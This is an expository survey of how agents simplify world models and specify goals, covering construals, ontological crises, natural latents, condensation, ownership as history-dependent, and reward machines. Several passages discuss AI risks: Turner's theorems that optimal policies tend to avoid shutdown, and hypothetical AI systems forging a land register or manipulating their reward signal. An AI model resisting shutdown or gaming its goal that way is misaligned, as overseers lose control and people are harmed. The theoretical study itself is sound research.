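In a second example, an animal meets insects, rodents and big cats, each in three sizes. It can hunt the insects and rodents but has to flee from the cats. Particular ways of hunting suit particular insects, while one method works for every rodent. Genewein and his co-authors compared a sensor that reports size with some random error and a sensor that makes the best use of the same amount of information, about 2 bits. The second sensor distinguishes the individual insects and separates rodents from cats. It doesn't distinguish one cat from another, because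 the animal should flee from all of them. When the researchers increased the penalty for varying the animal's actions, the best sensor distinguished only predators from prey.

The penalty in this theory depends on how much the agent's acts vary with the state, which may have little to do with how hard it is to choose them. Suppose an agent sees a number *n* and has to bet on whether the *n*th digit of π is even. A perfect policy needs at most one bit of information about *n*, even if the calculation takes years. Genewein and his co-authors connect information with effort by modelling an agent that tries out acts from its habit until it finds one good enough. They show that a choice that needs more information takes more tries. But the number of tries measures the whole effort only if the agent can evaluate each act quickly, and evaluating a bet on π can require a long calculation.

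### The simplified model with the best plan

An agent can also judge a simplified model by the plan it leads to. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call their version of this idea value-guided construal. A construal is a simplified version of the task that the agent treats as real when planning. Its value is the utility of the resulting plan in the real task, minus a penalty for keeping the construal in mind.

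Suppose Nora has to walk to the station. The route through the park takes 10 minutes, the high street 14 and the ring road 20. But the park gate is locked, so if she went that way she would have to turn back and would walk for 25 minutes in total. A market adds 2 minutes to the high street, and roadworks add 10 to the ring road. Suppose also that keeping an obstacle in mind is as bad for her as one extra minute of walking.

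| Obstacles in her model | Route she plans | Real time | Time plus mental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | park | 25 | 25 |
| gate | high street | 16 | 17 |
| market | park | 25 | 26 |
| gate and market | high street | 16 | 18 |
| all three | high street | 16 | 19 |

The best model includes only the gate. Nora will walk through the market, but she doesn't need to think about it beforehand because it doesn't change her route. Her model wrongly predicts that the walk will take 14 minutes, but it still leads to the best plan.

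Ho and colleagues contrast this with the standard view in psychology, economics and AI that people represent the whole task and then use shortcuts to plan. In their 2022 maze study, which tested the account, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle and, in some versions, had to remember where the obstacles were. As the account predicts, people tended to leave out obstacles that didn't affect their route. This is evidence about which obstacles people represent, but it doesn't establish that they compare possible construals in their heads.

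Nora could hardly fill in her table herself, because that requires knowing about all the obstacles and working out the real result of each plan. If she could do that, she would already have the answer, and the simplified model would save her no work. This is another form of the regress about deciding how long to deliberate.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way round this problem. It suggests that people start simulating with very few objects in mind, use the simulation to guide where they look next, and add relevant objects as they find them. Nora might imagine walking through the park, notice the locked gate and add it to her model, then imagine taking the high street and add the market. Even with the market, the high street takes only 16 minutes, so she would never have to consider the roadworks. She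 would have two obstacles in mind, one more than the best model contains, but she would have found them without surveying the whole town. In the paper's tests, a computer model built this way made useful predictions while representing only a small share of the objects.

### Goals that change after the simplification

Nora's best model is good only for choosing a route. If a friend calls to ask when she will arrive, she will give a time 2 minutes too early. A causal model of travel times would have to include the market, because the market affects how long the walk takes, whether or not it changes her route.

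A change of goal can do more damage to the delivery robot. Suppose the canteen originally paid 10 for a parcel, the same as the workshop. All five merging rules would let the robot treat the two rooms as one, and it would correctly take the short corridor. The canteen then cuts its payment to 4. A robot that can distinguish the rooms only has to update the canteen's payment, after which it switches to the workshop and earns 9. A robot that has merged them keeps going to the canteen and earns 4. It may notice that it is earning less, but lowering its estimate for "a room that takes parcels" won't help, because both corridors still seem to lead there.

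A causal model that includes where each parcel ends up would distinguish the rooms regardless of the payments. This makes it safer when payments change, but it still preserves only the effects that somebody chose to include. If it merged the bays, for example, it would not help a manager who later wanted the red bay cleared first. Keeping the rooms separate would also waste resources if the payments never changed.

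As a precaution, an agent can look at several tasks before deciding what to ignore. Walsh and colleagues propose solving a sample of related tasks, finding which features matter in each, and keeping every feature that matters in at least one. They illustrate this with a grid where each state has two coordinates, plus a colour and a counter value. The colour and the counter can each take *d* values, and *d* varies from task to task.

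| States may merge if they share | Features the method keeps | Number of states grows with |
|---|---|---|
| everything (no merging) | coordinates, colour, counter | *d*² |
| the optimal value of every act | coordinates, colour | *d* |
| the best act and its value | coordinates | neither feature |
| the best act | one coordinate | neither feature |

The loosest rule again discards too much, and an agent that plans with only one coordinate does worse than it could. The other two rules preserve the best plan in new tasks from the same family if the sample was large enough. If the sample was small or the new task is unusual, the method may have discarded a feature the agent needs. As with Nayebi's tests of memory, the range of tasks determines which distinctions matter.

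*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the dependence on a goal explicit and combines causal abstraction with the merging of states. It starts from a property that the agent's behaviour should have and finds which features of the state are causes with respect to that property. It then builds a smaller decision process from those features and measures how much performance the agent loses on standard benchmarks. The method has to analyse the whole process before simplifying it, so it doesn't yet make a large task easier to solve. One proposed remedy is to find the causes in small versions of a task and reuse them in larger ones, but this relies on the same features mattering in both.

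A designer who expects goals to change can keep a distinction as insurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the canteen will cut its payment before the next delivery. If it does, distinguishing between the rooms will save the robot 5. The distinction is therefore worth 0.5 on average for that delivery, and the robot should keep it if it costs less than that. To calculate this, the designer has to know which payments might change and how likely each change is. A designer who never considered that the canteen might pay less would merge the rooms.

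## Goals that refer to abstract things

The delivery robot's goal was a list of payments, so its designer could say exactly what counted as success. People's goals are mostly about things like friends, trees and health. In the 2020 post *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that these things are latent variables in a person's own world model, which makes it hard to say what achieving such a goal would mean.

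People care about how things really are, but they describe what they care about in terms from their own models of the world. Their goals aren't just about what they observe. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than a smiling face, which may hide misery. She may also hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, although she will never find out. Nor are the goals about complete physical states, since people cared about trees long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and nobody can take in the state of the whole world. Some of the terms in a person's model may refer to nothing. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied by merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what anyone could do to help her.

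Wentworth thinks many concepts do refer to something. Trees are a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one helps predict what others are like, so even an alien with a very different world model could notice the pattern.

An agent can act on such goals without working out her total utility. If her utility is a sum with one term for each person, and her options differ only in how they affect one person, she needs to compare only that person's term. She can therefore value the happiness of strangers she has never thought about. If nothing she does affects those strangers, her choices will not reveal how much she values their happiness.

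This is a practical problem for anyone who wants an AI system to pursue human goals. Wentworth imagines a system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they see mass graves in the pictures, but they don't notice killings that never reached the news. The system may conclude that people prefer mass killings to go unreported. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but then they would have to predict the consequences, and some actions might not fit their world models at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern person's.

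### When the world model is wrong

Suppose a seventeenth-century physician believes that health is a balance of four bodily fluids, the humours, and that a fever comes from too much blood. He wants his patient to be healthy and can either bleed him or prescribe rest. He thinks bleeding restores the balance 80% of the time and rest 40%. In fact, 50% of such patients recover if he bleeds them and 70% if they rest. The table shows the chance of success under three readings of his goal.

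| What would satisfy the goal | Bleeding | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| The humours are balanced, according to his own model | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The patient recovers | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The patient has less blood | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a physician wants to make his patient healthy, which he understands as balancing the humours. A helper who adopts his model will bleed the patient. A helper with a modern model, which has no humours, must decide what the physician's goal refers to. Recovery is the obvious candidate, but the physician's concept of health combines feeling well, having balanced humours and being in the state that bleeding produces. He has never had to say which of these matters to him, because they go together in his model.

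A reviewer of Wentworth's post suggests treating the person as a learner who starts with a loose model that leaves much open. Utilities attach to the states of that model, and every more detailed hypothesis includes a map from its states to those of the loose model. The physician's loose model might contain only the states "well" and "ill", with the humours as one hypothesis about what makes the difference. If he later came to believe in germs, his goal would carry over unchanged. The proposal's weakness is that the learner can never abandon the loose model. If it contains ghosts, she has to interpret every discovery as a fact about a world with ghosts in it.

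### Utility without complete worlds

Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that a rational agent need not be able to translate all her goals into physics. He calls the opposing view "reductive utility". On that view, the agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, and her utility function gives each configuration a number that a computer could calculate to any accuracy. If she values beauty, her utility function must then include a way to detect beauty in an arrangement of particles.

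Demski's alternative is Jeffrey's theory, which assigns desirabilities to propositions. He stresses that the theory doesn't need complete worlds, since every proposition, however detailed, may be divisible into more specific ones. A person can give a value directly to "my friend is happy", as long as that value is the correct average of the values of the more specific ways the friend could be happy. Tables and quarks have equal standing in the person's model, because she infers both from experience.

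Demski also objects to the requirement that utility be computable. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if she ever presses a button and −10 if she never does. If she never presses it, a program that reads the history of the world day by day can't calculate her utility, because however many days it has checked, she might still press the button later. But she can estimate her utility without the whole history. If she starts with a probability of 1/2 that she will never press the button, 1/4 that she will first press it on day one, 1/8 on day two, and so on, her expected utility is 0.

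| Days without pressing | Probability that she ever will | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

Each row follows from the one before by ordinary updating. Pressing the button at once is worth 10, so that is what she does.

A reviewer of Demski's post objects that this works only because the probabilities are convenient. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random, and a machine presses the button when the program halts. We can simulate the program for as many days as we like, but no algorithm can compute the probability that it ever halts, so the expected utility is uncomputable too. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utilities. Demski later conceded that he had combined three separate points and set up "a false dichotomy", since one could reject complete worlds without taking a view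 on computability.

The reviewer agrees that it is more natural to define preferences over things like human welfare than over quantum fields, but thinks Jeffrey's theory offers at best a hint of how to do it. That seems right. The theory lets the physician value balanced humours without knowing any physics. But once he is certain there are no humours, "the humours are balanced" has probability zero, and its desirability no longer affects his choices. He needs a rule for which proposition in his new model should have the value he gave to balanced humours.

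### Carrying a goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed such a rule for simple cases. De Blanc calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces the model in which its goal was defined. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer evaluate its goal. Defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives could avoid the crisis, but then the agent might manipulate its own reward signal instead of changing the world as its designers want.

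In de Blanc's method, each model has a finite number of hidden states, with probabilities for moving between them after each act and for each observation in each state. The agent looks for a map from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. It then gives each new state the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

To find the map, the agent also builds a second map in the opposite direction. It starts with a state of the new model, translates it into the old model, predicts the outcome of an act there and translates the prediction back. If the maps are good, the result will be close to what the new model predicts directly. The agent makes the same comparison starting from the old model, and also compares the observations that the two models predict. It adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

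De Blanc's example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. This was the best result from ten runs of his program:

| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model |
|---|---|
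| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, or 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent should therefore go to the fifth square, as most people would expect. De Blanc admits that one could also make a weak case for the fourth, because the corridor is longer than the agent had thought.

The answer is less satisfactory for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the old second square, the new second square would be worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5. The method gives the middle square the value of a gamble between two old squares, but an agent standing there wouldn't be uncertain about anything. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information, which is true of most squares, but the middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

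His program also found several maps that no small adjustment could improve, so he ran it ten times and kept the best. In some cases even a perfect search would leave a tie. Suppose both models also include a missing person who is either happy or unhappy, and who stays that way without affecting anything the agent will ever see. Swapping "happy" and "unhappy" in the best map produces another that fits equally well, because the method matches states only by how they behave and ignores their names. Under one map, the agent would be glad about a situation that it would regret under the other. The method therefore gives no answer for goals about things the agent will never observe, which are the kind Wentworth emphasised.

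De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hopes it will be a starting point for further work.

### Concepts that carry over between models

A different approach is to ask which concepts are sure to survive a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. They call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions:

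- *Mediation*: the parts are independent of each other, given the latent.
- *Redundancy*: each part is enough by itself to recover the latent.

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and the two parts are the first 500 tosses and the last 500. If we don't know the bias, the first half helps us predict the second, since after 300 heads in the first we would expect about 300 in the second. If we know that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, seeing the first half doesn't improve our prediction of the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also approximately satisfies redundancy, because either half is usually enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.04.

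Other summaries of the tosses meet only one of the conditions.

| Latent | Are the halves independent given it? | Can either half reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | yes | yes, approximately |
| Which side the coin favours | no | yes, nearly always |
| A full record of the first half | yes | no, only the first half can |

With more than two parts, a weaker form of redundancy requires only that we can recover the latent when any one part is left out. Any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a die give a good estimate of its bias, but a single roll gives a very poor one. Wentworth and Lorell get better guarantees by grouping the rolls into two halves, because the two forms of redundancy are the same when there are only two parts.

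Their main theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. The exact case has a short proof. Suppose we can work out *R* from either part, and the parts are independent given *M*. Then, given *M*, the value of *R* we get from one part is independent of the value we get from the other. But the two values are always equal, and two independent variables can always be equal only if neither varies. So once we know *M*, *R* can have only one value.

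It follows that if one agent's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that explains how the two parts are related. If both agents use natural latents, each can translate the other's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition guarantees that the first agent's latent is a function of the second's. The second agent could use the first part itself as its latent, like the full record in the table, or it could use the second part. To be a function of either, the first agent's latent must be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

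The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose every bias is equally likely and someone tosses the coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch. When the more common side differs between the two batches, the coin is usually almost fair.

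This guarantee assumes that the agents divide the world into the same two parts, give the same probabilities to everything that could happen in them, and each have a latent that fully explains why the parts are related. The agents may disagree about everything else, so the theorem can apply to the physician. Suppose he and a modern doctor agree on how a patient's morning symptoms relate to the evening ones, though not on whether bleeding helps, and the doctor's concept of an infection is natural over the two sets of symptoms. If the physician's theory of the humours fully explains how the symptoms are related, the state of the humours in his model must determine whether the patient has an infection, so the doctor can find her own concept inside his false theory. Her concept need not determine the state of the humours, however, if his theory contains details that can't be inferred from the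 symptoms, such as which organ holds the surplus blood.

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be determined from either part alone, and the parts must be independent once we know that quantity. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is a gas in a closed container, where the temperature can be determined from any sizeable region and distant regions share no other information.

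### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) has a similar aim, but it organises everything an agent knows about a subject, including what is relevant to only part of it. Demski's post explaining the theory, also called *Condensation* (2025), uses the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

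Suppose visitors may ask about fluid mechanics, population dynamics or both. Each subject needs 30 pages of its own, and both need the same 20 pages on differential equations.

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one subject | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 80 | 80 |
| One notebook for each subject, with the equations in both | 50 | 100 |
| A separate notebook for the equations | 50 | 80 |

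The third arrangement is at least as good as the others whatever visitors ask, so the clerks have a reason to treat differential equations as a subject in its own right. In the mathematical version, latent variables replace the notebooks and information replaces pages. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches only as much information as the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that if two agents condense the same answers almost perfectly, their latent variables approximately correspond.

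The condensation of the coin tosses has one latent for the bias, which is relevant to every toss, and others for what is specific to each toss. A natural latent includes only the shared part. The two theories are closely related because a perfect condensation requires that we can recover each shared latent from any one of the answers it contributes to.

Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests that there is a single correct way to represent the world. He would rather explain what different agents have in common without assuming that such a representation exists. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation doesn't yet reflect this difference, because it too gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latents.

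Some subjects have no perfect condensation, or even an approximate one. Suppose a light is on exactly when two switches match, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Visitors may ask about either switch or the light. Each answer contains one bit, and no two answers share any information, so the clerks need three notebooks of one bit each. But any two answers determine the third, so a visitor who asks all three questions needs only two bits, and no arrangement is ideal for every visitor.

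Demski also thinks that condensation is a poor model of thinking. It counts what the clerk fetches but not the work of using it, so it neglects computing time, as the ideal theories of rationality do. It also assumes that visitors ask several questions at once and that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and he finds these assumptions hard to justify except by their results. According to one reply in the comments on his post, Eisenstat's theorem is some evidence that different minds would represent the same problem in similar ways, because it proves that they do under some conditions. The commenter who got this reply asked how strong the evidence was, and was pessimistic about mathematical theories of this kind. They thought such theories need questionable assumptions to prove even very general theorems, and then leave out matters as important as computing time.

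### Do the things people value meet these conditions?

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate their conditions with temperature, the bias of a die and the colour of a bicycle, which are much simpler than health or friendship. They have indirect evidence that ordinary concepts carry over from one mind to another. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things that a word could mean. Researchers have also found what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to develop similar representations. This is good evidence that minds share many concepts, but the reason could be similar brains or the same training data rather than Wentworth and Lorell's conditions.

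Overall health doesn't seem to meet either condition. A doctor can't learn the state of a patient's knees by examining his liver, so no single part of the body reveals how healthy he is. An overall rating doesn't make the parts independent either, because if a patient with a middling rating has an excellent liver, some other part is probably unhealthy. Having measles is a better candidate because it shows in many parts of the body at once. Translating "health" might therefore mean translating many narrower concepts and working out how much each one matters to the person, which neither theory explains.

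Trees are difficult too. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers a picture in which one latent describes the rough shape of a tree and others describe its branches. His strongest results require that we can recover the tree's latent from any large enough sample of the points it affects, and that the tree and its branches are on clearly different scales. We can infer the tree's shape without looking at a tiny branch, but not without looking at a branch that makes up a large part of the tree. He expects that many natural cases, including the colours at different points of a visual scene, will not meet these conditions. His own worked example uses sums of dice rolls, and he describes it as rather artificial.

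He hopes for weaker theorems that would cover more cases. Suppose a quantity goes up or down by one each day. One person records its value at the end of each week, and another records it on different dates. The values in the two records don't match one to one, but each can be predicted fairly well from a few values in the other record. Similarly, a person's concept of a tree might correspond to a small group of concepts in another agent's model. That could be enough for translation, though somebody would still have to find the right group. Wentworth and Lorell note that even with exact natural latents, agents have to work out which words refer to which latents.

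The theorems also assume fixed probabilities, but an agent that pursues a goal changes them. At present, a friend's smile, her voice and her plans for the weekend all indicate whether she is happy, so happiness may come close to meeting the redundancy condition. A powerful agent that aimed at smiles could produce them without making her happy, and her smile would then no longer indicate happiness. Two concepts that agree in nearly every ordinary case can therefore differ in the cases such an agent brings about.

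Friendship also depends partly on the past. Two people may behave the same way towards each other today whether they have been friends for thirty years or one is an impostor who has studied the other's letters. If no present fact distinguishes the two cases, no latent variable recovered from present facts will distinguish them either, although most people would care which was true.

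## Ownership, promises and other facts that depend on history

Suppose Clara owns a house. In one history she sells it to Leo, and the land registry replaces her name with his. In another, Leo forges her signature, and the registry makes the same change. Years later the money is gone, nobody remembers how Leo got the house, and every other trace of the difference has faded. The two histories have then led to the same physical state. A utility function over present states gives each state one number, so it can't rank the sale above the theft. If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact position of every particle may still encode what happened, but no agent could read it.

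In the LessWrong exchange, the example of house ownership led to the idea of a protocol abstraction, an extra variable that follows rules people have made up, mainly so that they can coordinate. A causal abstraction, by contrast, groups things with similar effects, as "heat" covers many different motions of molecules. By that standard, the sale and the theft now belong in the same group, because everything that follows will be the same. Anyone who thinks Leo owns the house in only one of the cases is keeping a distinction that a good causal model would discard.

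Some concepts depend on both a thing's effects and its history. We can recognise a person throughout her life partly because she goes on having similar effects. But if a machine made a perfect copy of her and destroyed the original, some people would deny that the copy was her, even though it differed from her only in its history.

### What the rules add to the physical facts

Philosophers have studied such variables under other names. John Searle analysed what he called institutional facts with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a signed deed counts as the transfer of a house under a particular legal system. Searle and Barry Smith debate the formula in *The Construction of Social Reality*. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle says the purpose of institutional facts is to create powers, such as rights and duties. People who recognise these powers have reasons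 to act that don't depend on what they want.

If Leo has promised to repay a loan, for example, he has a reason to repay it even if he would rather keep the money. This suggests another answer to Parfit's case of the driver in the desert. An agent who follows causal decision theory and cares enough about keeping promises will pay the driver once she is safe in the city, because her utility depends on the promise she made in the desert. She doesn't need to adopt an updateless decision theory.

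Searle's formula doesn't specify which rules people should have. Robert Nozick, who published Newcomb's problem, proposed some for property. Pomona College's *Nozick on Justice* divides them into principles for acquiring things, transferring them, and rectifying violations of the first two. In an example from Essential Scholars (2023), Smith steals Brown's car and gives it to Jones. Jones isn't entitled to the car, because Smith had no right to give it away. Nozick contrasted this historical account with "end-state principles", which judge a distribution by how things stand at one time. A utility function over present states is an end-state principle in his sense.

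In nearly every case an AI system sees in training, the registered owner of a house is also its rightful owner. The person who raised the subject on LessWrong worried that a system might therefore learn the simpler concept of being *recorded* as the owner. If someone then asked it to get her a house, it could alter the register.

### Utility functions over whole histories

One participant in the exchange suggested solving this by giving utilities to whole trajectories. A trajectory in which Clara signs the deed can then have a utility of 1, and one in which Leo forges it a utility of 0. This distinguishes the two cases, but it permits so many utility functions that any behaviour maximises one of them.

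The proof is short. Let π be any deterministic policy, which chooses an act π(*h*) after each history *h* of earlier states and acts. For a task with *T* steps, define the utility of a trajectory as

*U* = the number of steps *t* at which the act *aₜ* equals π(*hₜ*).

An agent that follows π scores *T* whatever happens in its environment. No trajectory can score more than *T*, so π maximises expected utility. Any policy that has some chance of departing from π scores less than *T* when it does, so its expected utility is lower. This result is stronger than the one we would get by giving every trajectory the same utility, which would make every policy optimal.

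Rohin Shah uses this construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A". Each maximises the expected value of some utility function over histories, and neither can be exploited in any particular way. Shah argues that even if advanced AI systems look like expected utility maximisers, we can't infer from this whether they will have goals in the ordinary sense, and that many of the dangers people associate with such maximisers come from having goals.

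Shah grants that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is more interesting when the outcomes are snapshots of the world, but adds that utilities over snapshots can't capture everything we care about, as the house example shows. Restricting outcomes to present states leaves out ownership and promises, but if decision theorists allow any function of the whole trajectory, "maximise your expected utility" no longer rules out any policy, including a burglar's.

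Katja Grace replied in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that these arguments still push agents towards having goals. This is compatible with Shah's proof as long as the agent already cares about something narrower than its exact trajectory. The cyclic trader does if she wants money for what it buys, but the twitching robot does not, so its twitching wastes nothing it cares about.

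### Would such agents seek power?

The participant who suggested trajectories had a different worry, that utility functions over them might be "extraordinarily power-seeking" by the standards of Alexander Turner's theorems.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, including by avoiding shutdown. "Most" here means that we take any reward function, reassign its numbers to the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each act. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains the symmetry as one region of the environment containing a copy of another. An act that leads to the larger region tends to be optimal.

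In 2021 Turner extended the argument to utilities over histories and found that the result depends heavily on what the histories include. Suppose a robot first chooses whether to switch itself off. Either way, it then presses one of four buttons at each of ten steps. If it is on, its screen shows the number of the latest button. If it is off, the buttons do nothing and the screen stays dark. Suppose also that no two outcomes have the same utility.

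| What the utilities attach to | Outcomes if it switches off | Outcomes if it stays on | Reassignments that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| The sequence of screens | 1 | 1,048,576 | 99.9999% |
| The sequence of screens and button presses | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 50% |

The percentages follow from the number of outcomes, because each outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility. When the utilities also depend on the presses, the robot has as many possible histories when it is off as when it is on, so it no longer tends to favour either state.

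So the worry holds for trajectories that contain only what the agent observes, but not for trajectories that also contain its acts, at least in a deterministic world like the robot's. Shah's construction uses acts, so it belongs with the functions that show no tendency towards power. A function can distinguish Clara's sale from Leo's forgery without mentioning the agent's acts, because the world went through different states in the two histories. Such a function could therefore belong to the group with the strongest tendency towards power.

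However, that tendency describes functions whose numbers have been shuffled at random, and nobody's concern for property is like that. Suppose a robot's utility is 1 if it never takes a house without the owner's consent and 0 otherwise. It can score 1 by switching itself off, and it gains nothing by staying on. Turner wrote in 2023 that his 2021 results were correct in their narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal.

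In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that agents are optimal. In their simplified game of Pac-Man, the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Death is best in only two of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. They show that a similar imbalance holds for any decision procedure that is *retargetable*, meaning roughly that whenever its settings lead it to choose death, rearranging them leads it to survive. This includes some procedures that don't maximise anything, but not one that chooses death whatever its settings. The result still counts possible settings, so it doesn't establish which ones a designer or a training process is likely to produce. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful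 for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may predict little, partly because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

### Keeping a ledger

A narrower remedy is to add one variable to the state for each fact that depends on history. For the house, let *oₜ* be the rightful owner at time *t*. The agent updates this ledger by a fixed rule:

- *oₜ₊₁* = *b*, if *oₜ* knowingly signs the house over to *b* at time *t*
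- *oₜ₊₁* = *oₜ* otherwise

A fuller rule would also cover inheritance, compensation and court orders. The table adds Leo's later sale of the house to Maya, who knows nothing about its past.

| Event | Registered owner | Ledger if Leo bought the house | Ledger if Leo forged the deed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Clara | Clara | Clara |
| The registry enters Leo's name | Leo | Leo | Clara |
| Leo sells to Maya | Maya | Maya | Clara |

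The register is part of the physical world, whereas the ledger is a variable in the agent's world model. A utility function over the physical state and the ledger can assign different utilities to the two histories without referring to anything else in the past.

An agent asked to return a house to its owner needs a record of ownership, because the right act today depends on what happened years ago. It doesn't need that record just to avoid stealing the house, since a penalty at the moment it forges a deed would be enough.

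Reinforcement learning researchers have a general version of this device. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, develop an idea they first published in 2018. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states. A *labelling function* *L* picks out the important events in each step of the environment, from state *s* through act *a* to state *s′*, and the machine moves from its state *u* to

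*u′* = δ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)),

where δ is a fixed transition rule. The reward depends on *u* as well as on what has just happened. In one of their examples, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine changes state when the robot picks up the coffee, and from then on it gives a reward of 1 for reaching the office. If the robot steps on a decoration, the episode ends with no reward.

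The rewards in this task are not Markov with respect to the robot's position, because arriving at the office earns 1 or 0 depending on where the robot has been. They become Markov once we include the machine's state in the situation. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as holding just enough memory for this, so standard learning algorithms work again. The ledger for Clara's house is the same kind of machine, with one internal state for each possible owner.

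### What memory makes possible

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed without extra memory. One is to move always in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. For a simpler case, suppose a robot passes through two corridors and must keep to the same side in both, but either side will do.

Suppose some Markov reward made both "left, left" and "right, right" optimal. Left and right would then both be optimal in each corridor, so "left, right" would be optimal too, although it breaks the rule. If a ledger records which side the robot took first, the designer can reward the robot for taking the same side again.

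Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three acts. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no Markov reward could express. Markov rewards could express a smaller share of the sets as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that reward machines can produce some rankings of policies that Markov rewards can't.

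A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't keep a count that has no upper limit. It can, for example, use 101 states to track a debt in whole pounds that never exceeds £100. The labelling function also has to recognise the events that matter. If it treats a forgery of Clara's signature as genuine, the ledger will be wrong from then on.

Adding a ledger also keeps the tendency to seek power close to what it is when utility depends only on the present state. Suppose the robot with the screen has a ledger that records only whether the number 3 has ever appeared. If the robot stays on, it can finish in seven combinations of screen and ledger, because 1, 2 and 4 can each appear with "yes" or "no", while a final 3 can appear only with "yes". If it switches off, it can finish in one. Staying on is then best in 87.5% of the reassignments, compared with 80% without the ledger and 99.9999%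 for full sequences of screens.

But a designer could also add a ledger that records whether a robot has twitched on schedule so far, and Shah's construction would work as before. So adding memory doesn't restore content to the theory unless something limits which rules may govern the ledger.

### Whose rules count?

By the rule above, Clara still owns the house after Maya has paid for it. Another rule might protect honest buyers and make Maya the owner. Both rules use the same history, and an agent could follow either one with consistent preferences, so the axioms of decision theory don't favour one over the other. An agent that cares about "the owner" has to know whether this means the owner under the law in force, under the rules the parties accepted, or under a moral theory such as Nozick's. If the law changes after the sale, the agent also has to know which version applies.

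Searle's account makes who owns something depend on what people collectively recognise, but people can accept a rule and still misapply it. Everyone in Clara's town might agree that forged deeds transfer nothing, yet treat Leo as the owner because they don't know about the forgery. He isn't the owner under their own rule, so an agent that wants to respect their rules has to decide whether to follow the rule or their belief about who the owner is.

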